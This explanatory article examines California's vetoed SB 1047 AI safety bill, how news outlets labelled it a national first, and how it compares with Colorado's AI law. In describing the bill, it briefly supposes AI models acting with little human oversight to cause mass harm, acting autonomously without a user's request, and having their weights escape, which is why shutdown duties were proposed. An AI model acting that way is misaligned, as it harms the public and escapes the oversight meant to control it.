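# Was SB 1047 the "first-in-nation AI safety bill"? The label in coverage of the 2024 veto

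## What would SB 1047 have done, and why was it vetoed?

California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature approved it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many news reports of the veto called the bill a national first, though their wording varied.

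A California bill passes when the Senate and the Assembly approve the same text. The governor can then sign it into law or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. A signed law usually takes effect the following 1 January, though some of its duties may start later. SB 1047 passed, but Newsom vetoed it, so no part of it took effect.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to draft a letter as well as answer questions about chemistry. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, but the correlation is loose, which was part of Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill.

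### Which models and which harms

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that went to the governor, an AI model counted as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the developer estimated that this computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill separately regulated computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would need between eleven and twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

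A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. The original developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Because of untidy drafting, a copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million was, read literally, neither a new covered model nor a derivative, although the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications.

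SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could not have lowered the dollar floors, which would have risen with inflation.

What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

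- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human had done it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
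- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm caused by software that used the model as one component, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. The definition did not cover biased hiring tools, faked videos or most other AI problems then before legislatures.

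### Duties, penalties and new state bodies

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

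Full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise says that firms had to be able to turn off models "they directly control". A company that had released its model for public download did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines.

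Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The standard throughout was reasonable care, and a court applying it could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models.

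From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. These incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

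The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers of covered models from preventing employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. The rules also covered warnings about models below the thresholds and cases where the employer had broken no law.

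The Attorney General would have been the main enforcer, with the power to sue developers. A first violation could have brought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill put no such condition on injunctions, so the Attorney General could in principle have asked a court to step in earlier.

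The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, including an expert on weapons of mass destruction and a member of the open-source community, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Newsom later said the board would "oversee the development" of these models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, uses similar wording. In the final text, the board's stated role was narrower. It would have had to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations on thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing critical harm, before they took effect.

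The bill's remaining part, CalCompute, was a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to computing. The bill would only have set up a 14-person consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Lawmakers amended it repeatedly in the Assembly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The last two followed the Assembly Appropriations Committee's approval of the bill in mid-August with "significant amendments", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill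 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day. The legislature presented it to Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to decide, according to Tong's Reuters report *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* (2024). He vetoed it on 29 September.

Published counts of the Assembly vote differ widely. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported 41–9 on the afternoon of the vote, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported 41–7 the next day. Two weeks later, Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reported 45–15. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, gives 49–15, and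 Wikipedia gives 48–16.

Wikipedia is right about the Assembly vote. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 members voting aye and 16 voting no. The lower counts appear to be early tallies, which can fall well short of the final count because the Assembly lets members add or change votes after the roll call, as long as the result stands. The 49–15 count from Wiener's office also totals 64 votes, so one member may have switched from aye to no after the office wrote its release. But the journal lists such switches on other bills that day and none on SB 1047, so a miscount is also possible. For the final Senate vote, Wiener's office and Bloomberg Law both reported 29–9, but Wikipedia gives 30–9.

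### Newsom's reasons and Wiener's reply

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for safety protocols with enforceable consequences, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he objected to SB 1047's criteria for which models to regulate.

Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. This is a fair reading of the text. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the statute fixed the $100 million floor, so a model trained for a few million dollars would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was. It is less clear why this was a reason for a veto, which left small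 models no better controlled than before and kept the bill's duties from applying to large ones.

He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The duties did attach to the model and did not vary with the task. But they concerned only critical harm, and a developer that had tested and documented a model once did not have to start again for each routine use by a customer. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went further and argued that rules on use come too late, because once a company has built a dangerous system, the state has no way to enforce limits on what people do with it. The underlying disagreement is about whether the risk lies in what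 a model can do in anyone's hands, which would justify regulating the model, or in putting AI in charge of, say, a hospital ward, which would justify regulating the deployment.

Newsom's third complaint was about evidence. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was then developing. SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

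Wiener answered the same day in a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summed up the governor's case as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". That summary has some merit, since Newsom's point about small models calls for a wider law and his point about basic functions for a narrower one, though a law built around risky uses could in theory satisfy both. Wiener replied to the charge of thin evidence that leading AI researchers had helped to craft the bill and that any such implication was "patently absurd", which appeals to the researchers' standing rather than to data. He complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended. He also said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from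 U.S. policymakers", only voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

He did not directly address the small-model objection. Earlier he had presented the thresholds as a strength because, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported, they would exempt most smaller startups. That answered the charge that the bill would burden small companies, but not the worry about what a small company might build.

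When he vetoed the bill, Newsom also announced that academics including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li would head a review of the capabilities and risks of leading models. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group in the next session. The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than SB 1047 had won there.

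## What exactly did the coverage call "first", and where did the phrase come from?

After the veto, one outlet reported that Newsom had blocked the country's first safety measures for large AI models, another said the first AI safety bill, and a third said the first AI law. The claim about large models concerns a handful of systems, while the claim about AI law covers every use of the technology. The latter was false because Colorado had already enacted a broad AI law and Newsom had signed several narrower ones that month.

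### How one story produced all three claims

All three versions come from a single report by the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint. ABC News, for example, published it under the headline *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. AP wrote in the opening sentence that the bill aimed to establish "first-in-the-nation safety measures for large artificial intelligence models". This claim covers only safety measures for large models.

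AP's headline uses the phrase "first-in-nation AI safety measures" and doesn't mention large models. The wording came from AP rather than ABC, since another reprint, Associated Press' *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024), also has it. CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* is a shortened version of the text, with "measures" in the headline changed to "bill". That changes the claim, because a first bill need only be the first that someone proposed, whereas first measures have to be new as rules. Euronews' *California governor Gavin Newsom vetoes landmark AI bill*, which credits both Euronews and AP, has a summary line above the story that also omits "safety", describing SB 1047 as a bill that "would have been the first AI law in the US".

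These versions are ordered by breadth, which may not be the order in which they were written. A one-line AP alert, which ABC News also carried, probably went out before the full story, and it doesn't mention large models. AP may therefore have added that limit when it had room for a full sentence, rather than cutting it to make a headline. CBS and Euronews have less of an excuse, because both printed AP's narrower sentence directly below their own broader one.

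AP was more cautious in the body of its story than in the opening. The second paragraph describes "some of the first regulations on large-scale AI models in the nation" and attributes that description to the bill's supporters. AP did not explain the change from "first" to "some of the first".

Further down, AP reported that Newsom had signed "some of the toughest laws in the country" against election deepfakes that month, along with measures protecting Hollywood workers from unauthorized use of AI. SB 1047 therefore could not have been the first AI law in the US. CBS and Euronews left that paragraph out, so their readers learned that the legislature had passed a host of AI bills, but not that any had become law. AP also compared SB 1047 with Europe's rules, which it called more comprehensive, but it did not name Colorado. It mentioned lawmakers in other states only as people who might copy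 California.

### What other outlets wrote

Newsrooms that wrote their own reports made a wider range of claims. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* and Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes major AI safety bill* both used "first-in-the-nation". Yahoo Finance put its own version of the claim in the headline of a report that the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *Newsom vetoes US's first bill aimed at regulating large-scale artificial intelligence* (2024). BBC's *California governor blocks landmark AI safety bill* and Bloomberg Law's *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (2024) hedged the claim.

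A National Public Radio (NPR) report, published by member station Michigan Public as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, instead ranked the bill by its reach or ambition, as did a report by the California newsroom CalMatters that ran on CALO News. The table lists the claims that the bill was a first, roughly from narrowest to broadest, and then the rankings.

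| Where | Words used | First or greatest in what |
|---|---|---|
| Pluribus News | "first-in-the-nation bill", on models that "cost more than $100 million to train" | First bill on models above set thresholds |
| AP's opening sentence, on ABC News | "first-in-the-nation safety measures for large artificial intelligence models" | First safety measures for large models |
| Yahoo Finance, on Awesome Capital | "US's first bill aimed at regulating large-scale artificial intelligence" | First bill on large-scale AI |
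| Bloomberg, on Bloomberg Law | "among the first to hold AI developers accountable for any severe harm" | Among the first on developers' responsibility for severe harm |
| Axios | "first-in-the-nation safety regulations against AI misuse" | First safety rules on misuse of AI of any size |
| AP's headline, on ABC News | "first-in-nation AI safety measures" | First safety measures for AI of any size |
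| CBS News, headline | "first-in-nation AI safety bill" | First AI safety bill |
| BBC | "some of the first regulations on AI in the US" | Among the first AI rules of any kind |
| Euronews, summary line | "the first AI law in the US" | First AI law of any kind |
| Bloomberg, on Bloomberg Law | "one of the most comprehensive policies governing the safety of artificial intelligence" | Among the broadest AI safety policies |
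| NPR, on Michigan Public | "most far-reaching regulations on the booming artificial intelligence industry" | Greatest reach of any US regulation of the industry |
| CalMatters, on CALO News | "most ambitious", among bills "approved by the Legislature this year" | Most ambitious AI bill of one state in one year |

Both AP and the BBC used "some of the first", but AP applied it to rules on large-scale models and the BBC to rules on AI in general. The BBC also reported that Newsom had signed 17 bills in the preceding weeks, including ones on deepfakes, so its "some of the first" must be read loosely. Wiener had complained about the lack of binding restrictions on companies building "an extremely powerful technology", which the BBC broadened to "AI companies".

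NPR made the boldest claim about reach, but it also gave readers some way to check it. Its report says that Colorado and Utah have "more narrowly tailored" AI laws, which deal with bias in employment and health care and with other consumer concerns. Legal Dive also mentioned Colorado's law. NPR was less careful in the text around its story. A photo caption calls SB 1047 "the nation's strictest AI safety law" and gives the wrong bill number, while a teaser on another station's site, WFDD's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, uses the weaker phrase "one of the nation's most far-reaching regulations".

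Bloomberg's word "comprehensive" is an odd fit for a bill that covered very few models and only the gravest harms. West Hawaii Today ran what appears to be an earlier version of the same story, with the phrase "one of the most consequential". That suits the bill better because it would have bound some of the largest companies in the industry. Newsom's office made a similar boast that Sunday about the 17 bills he had signed, calling them "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation" on generative AI, according to Pluribus News.

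Not every report of the veto used a superlative. Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (2024) opens with "hotly contested", and Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024), in Fortune, does not call the bill a first.

### Where "first-in-the-nation" came from

Wiener did not use this phrase when he introduced the bill. In February 2024, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* presented SB 1047 as building on Newsom's 2023 executive order and complementing federal work.

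Reporters were calling the bill new by the summer. In early July, AP described it as a "first-of-its-kind bill" in a story ABC News ran as *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. A mid-August repost of The New York Times' *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* used the phrase "first-of-their-kind safety rules". Neither phrase by itself makes clear what kind the writer meant. Brice (2024) was more specific on 26 August, writing in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that SB 1047 would be the first in the US to require companies building large-scale models to test them for safety.

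Two days later the Assembly passed the bill, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced "first-in-the-nation safeguards". It used the same words the next day in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and again in its statement on the veto. All three releases list the harms the safeguards are meant to prevent: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and "automated crime".

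AP's report on the Assembly vote, which ABC News published as *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, refers to "first-in-the-nation safety measures" for the largest AI systems. It also quotes Wiener's statement from that day, with wording that matches the release. On 29 August, Bloomberg Law wrote of "first-in-the-nation rules" to prevent catastrophic risks. A month later, AP used the phrase again in its veto story, which quotes Wiener's statement on the veto.

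This order of dates suggests that the phrase passed from Wiener's office to the press, but it does not prove that anyone copied it. AP had called the bill the first of its kind eight weeks before the August releases. *California senator urges passage of pioneering AI safety bill*, an undated Pluribus News report, describes a "first-in-the-nation framework" for the most powerful AI systems. It says Wiener was making a final push before lawmakers adjourned "later this week", so it probably came out shortly before the Assembly vote and the release of 28 August. "First-in-the-nation" is also a stock phrase in American politics, long used for New Hampshire's presidential primary, so a senator's press office and a statehouse reporter could each have chosen it independently.

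In these releases, Wiener's office called the bill the first with safeguards against particular harms. AP's claim was also narrow, but it specified the size of the model instead of the harms. Headlines then dropped the size, which produced the broadest versions. In 2025, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* made an even more specific claim about a later bill, SB 53, crediting it with the nation's first "transparency requirements for safety plans" on the most advanced models.

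### Can the shorter versions be defended?

Reporters have a reasonable case for calling SB 1047 the first AI safety bill. Headlines are short, and in 2024 people who worked on AI policy often used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes from very powerful models. In that narrow sense, a law against biased hiring software is an AI law but not an AI safety law, so Colorado's law doesn't count against the label. The label is much harder to defend if AI safety means protection from any harm that AI does.

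The narrow meaning of "safety" was in use before the veto. In mid-August, Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) treated "public safety rules around AI models" and rules against discrimination by algorithms as separate matters. The name of one of SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reflects the same usage. AP also described a failed bill against discrimination in hiring as one of two "other sweeping AI proposals", not as a safety bill.

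But AP's readers were not mostly policy specialists, and the story did not distinguish between the two meanings. AP reported that supporters said SB 1047 would have been a good first step for a technology raising concerns about "job loss, misinformation, invasions of privacy and automation bias". The bill's definition of critical harm covered none of those. A reader who saw that paragraph under the headline could easily have concluded that "AI safety" included all of them. Even a reader with a stricter idea of safety might have thought of driverless cars, for which California had safety rules long before 2024.

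Lack of space doesn't fully explain why AP's veto headline left out the bill's limit to large models. AP's August headline, "California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models", is a word shorter and includes that limit. KQED's veto headline, "California Blinks: Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Catastrophic Harms", specifies the kind of AI bill in about as many words as AP used.

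AP's opening sentence and the versions from Pluribus and Yahoo Finance don't need this defence, because each specifies large or expensive models. The AP and CBS headlines are accurate only if "AI safety" is read in its narrow sense. A specialist would probably have read it that way, but a general reader had no reason to.

Axios' wording is weaker. "Misuse" naturally includes election deepfakes, which Newsom had just signed laws against, and it leaves out the bill's provisions on models acting with little human oversight. Axios updated its report, but the editor's note lists only added details from Newsom's announcement, not a correction to the phrase. The ABC copy of AP's veto story has no correction either.

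The BBC and Bloomberg qualified their claims enough to make them defensible, though Bloomberg's phrase "severe harm" also gives the reader some information about the bill. CalMatters compared SB 1047 only with other bills from the same legislature in the same year, so laws elsewhere cannot make its claim false. NPR's ranking depends on whether "far-reaching" refers to the weight of the duties or the number of companies and people affected.

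Neither argument justifies Euronews's claim. It appeared in a full sentence of 27 words, which had room for a qualifier, and it did not include the word "safety", which a specialist could have read narrowly.

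## Which AI laws did states already have, and was SB 1047 more sweeping than Colorado's?

States had passed dozens of AI laws by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The broadest was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It covered far more companies than SB 1047 would have, though SB 1047 would have put heavier duties on the few it reached.

Euronews' claim that SB 1047 would have been "the first AI law in the US" was wrong by more than a decade. All the laws in this table were in effect before the veto.

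| Law | In effect from | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, Assembly Bill 511 (2011) | March 2012 | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | January 2020 | Employers' use of AI to analyze video interviews, which requires notice and consent |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | January 2023, with enforcement from July 2023 | Automated hiring tools, which need a yearly bias audit |
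| Utah, SB 149 | May 2024 | Disclosure to consumers that they are dealing with generative AI |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Unauthorized imitation of a person's voice, including by AI |

The Nevada law also counts against the "AI safety" headlines, because it dealt with AI safety, in the everyday sense of the words, 13 years before SB 1047. It defined artificial intelligence roughly as the use of computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behavior, and an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI to drive itself. The legislature ordered the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to set minimum safety standards for these cars, but did not write safety rules of its own.

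Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 49 AI-related state laws passed in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The count is broad, since a law can mention AI without doing much about it, and the 2024 figure includes laws passed after the veto. But the 2023 figure alone shows that SB 1047 would not have been the first AI law.

### What Colorado's law required

Colorado regulated AI by how it was used. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system of any size or cost was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the terms of, education, jobs, loans or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal help.

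To be a substantial factor, an AI system's output had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the result. A summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024), joins these conditions with "or", which would make almost any AI output a substantial factor. The statute used "and", but its definition was still broad because it expressly included any AI recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision.

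Colorado's law addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, disability, sex or another protected trait. It required developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026.

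Developers had to give deployers documentation on a high-risk system's training data, limitations, testing and proper use. They also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the Attorney General and every deployer it knew of.

Deployers had more to do:

- run a risk management program, judged partly against recognized standards such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework;
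- complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- tell people before a decision that AI would be making it or helping to make it;
- give anyone who received an adverse decision the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the Attorney General within 90 days.

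One duty also applied to systems that weren't high-risk. Any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to make sure those consumers knew it was AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Colorado's law had extensive exemptions. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the public summary if it didn't train the system on its own data and met some other conditions. It still owed reasonable care and had to notify people and hear appeals. The law treated banks as compliant if they were examined under equivalent rules, and insurers as compliant if they were subject to an earlier Colorado statute on discrimination by algorithms. It also exempted many systems that a federal agency had approved.

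Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, and it gave individuals no new right to sue. A company that followed the law's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense if it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework.

### Colorado had the labels first

Several outlets had already described Colorado's law in the terms that others would use for SB 1047 in September. The Hill called it a "first-in-the-nation law". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that it would give Colorado "the most far-reaching regulations on artificial intelligence in the nation". NPR wrote nearly the same thing about SB 1047 four months later.

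These labels were not always accurate for Colorado either. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* opens by calling Colorado the first state to create "a regulatory framework for artificial intelligence". Utah's SB 149, which took effect 16 days before Polis signed Colorado's law, is arguably such a framework too, though a much thinner one. Newsline's headline is more accurate than its opening sentence because it includes the word "sweeping"; the reverse was true of AP's story on SB 1047. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also uses "first-in-the-nation", but limits the claim to laws on the use of AI in important decisions about people's access to jobs, housing and other necessities.

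In a letter to lawmakers about his reservations, Polis described Colorado's bill as "among the first in the country" to attempt to regulate the industry "on such a scale" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). His wording was more careful than that of most reporters because it allowed for Utah's law and the narrower laws before it.

Colorado's law had been signed but was not yet in effect when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed the California bill, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, 13 months before Colorado's duties were due to start. Reporters could therefore have written that SB 1047 would take effect before Colorado's law, but those who called the bill a first didn't make that claim.

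### Which was more sweeping?

Colorado's law covered many more organizations than SB 1047 would have. Foley & Lardner noted that it applied to all developers and deployers of high-risk systems doing business in the state, however few consumers they affected. These included a large share of the employers, lenders, landlords, schools and hospitals that used AI to make decisions about people. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to companies training models above its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. AP reported at the time that no existing model met those thresholds, so the bill's main duties would have applied to nobody on the day of the veto. AP also reported that some experts expected this to change within a year.

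SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and Colorado's law with unlawful discrimination, so the harms barely overlap. Neither measure covered everything the other did. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon would not have violated Colorado's law, and a hiring tool that rejected every applicant over 50 would not have violated SB 1047. The harms SB 1047 covered are far worse individually, but discrimination in hiring or lending is already common.

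SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than Colorado's law. Both used the standard of reasonable care, but SB 1047 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Colorado's law had no such ban, although a company that kept using a system it knew to be discriminatory would have had trouble showing reasonable care. SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor and a published report, whereas a Colorado deployer could write its own impact assessment and keep it private unless the Attorney General asked for it. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 90 days under Colorado's law.

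Penalties are harder to compare. SB 1047's penalties were capped at a percentage of the cost of a model's training compute, and they applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Colorado's 2024 law set no amount but made each violation an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives a maximum of $20,000 per violation for the 2026 law that replaced it. The 2026 law is enforced through the same act, so the 2024 law presumably had the same maximum. A Colorado company could have been liable for missing paperwork even if nobody was harmed, but the penalties would have been small unless it committed many violations.

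NPR's "most far-reaching" is therefore hard to defend if it refers to how much a law covers, and NPR's description of Colorado's law as "more narrowly tailored" is odd, since that law applied to eight areas of life. NPR has a better case if "far-reaching" means how deeply a law intervenes in what AI developers do. Bloomberg used the phrase more naturally, for Colorado's law. In 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* still called that law "the broadest measure enacted by any state thus far".

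### Two companies under both laws

Suppose a company with 200 employees uses AI software to score job applicants in Colorado and interviews only those with high scores. The score is a basis for deciding who gets a job, so the software is a high-risk system under Colorado's 2024 law and the company is a deployer. This would have been a typical case. The National Law Review predicted that employers "will almost certainly be deployers", particularly in hiring.

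The company is too large for the small-business exemption, so it would need a risk program and a yearly impact assessment of the software. HR Dive (2024), a trade publication, reported that employers would have to assess "all AI systems" and reassess them after "any modifications", but the law requires this only for high-risk systems and substantial modifications, so the company wouldn't need to assess its spam filter. The company would have to tell applicants about the software beforehand, and give those it rejected the reasons and a way to appeal. The software's vendor would have its own duties as a developer.

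SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on this company. Even if the vendor had built the software on a covered model, the bill's duties would have fallen on the model's developer.

A laboratory that trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, would have exceeded both of SB 1047's thresholds. Before training, the laboratory would have needed security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and from 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. At $20,000 per violation, a company would have to violate Colorado's law 750 times to face $15 million in penalties.

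Colorado's law would have affected this laboratory much less. Training a large model did not trigger it. The law also excluded chatbots that provide information and answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in consequential decisions. The laboratory would still have had to make sure Coloradans knew they were talking to an AI system. It would have been the developer of a high-risk system if it sold a hiring product based on the model, and a deployer if it used the model to screen its own applicants.

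The difficult case is a customer who turns the general model into a hiring tool without the laboratory's involvement. A developer's duty of care covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", so a laboratory whose contract ruled out hiring could have argued that it had no such duty. The customer might then have counted as a developer itself if its changes to the model created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

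### Newsom's objections and Colorado's approach

The law firm Covington & Burling observed after the veto that Newsom had asked in his message for a risk-based approach like Colorado's. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, which are close to the tests in Colorado's law. Colorado's approach also avoids his objection about small models, since the law covered a hiring tool that cost a few thousand dollars to build if it helped decide who got a job.

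But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a law like Colorado's would not have met that need. Such a law covers consequential decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, so it would not apply to someone who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack. A risk-based law could add dangerous uses of that kind to its list, but it would still have to make someone other than the attacker responsible for preventing them, because an attacker is unlikely to comply.

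### Did Colorado's 2024 duties ever bind anyone?

Colorado's law never operated as its sponsors had planned. Polis called a special session in 2025, but lawmakers could not agree on amendments and instead postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that he signed the delay on 28 August 2025 and was worried about costs to businesses and to state and local governments.

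On 9 April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the law. HR Dive (2026) reported that the company alleged the law violated several parts of the U.S. Constitution. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg described this as the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI. The same day, Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, joined a motion to suspend enforcement while lawmakers worked on a replacement.

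Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the motion on 27 April. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026) quotes his finding that a stay "does not negatively impact nonparties". Bloomberg Government reported that the order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds.

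Accounts differ on whom this protects. The Gazette (2026), a Colorado newspaper, reported that the motion contained a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. But Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes a broader passage, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he finished making rules. Other companies may therefore be relying partly on a statement of intent.

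Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Many lawyers concluded that the 2024 law would never apply. Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that it "will not take effect", and ArentFox Schiff wrote that Colorado had scrapped it before it took effect.

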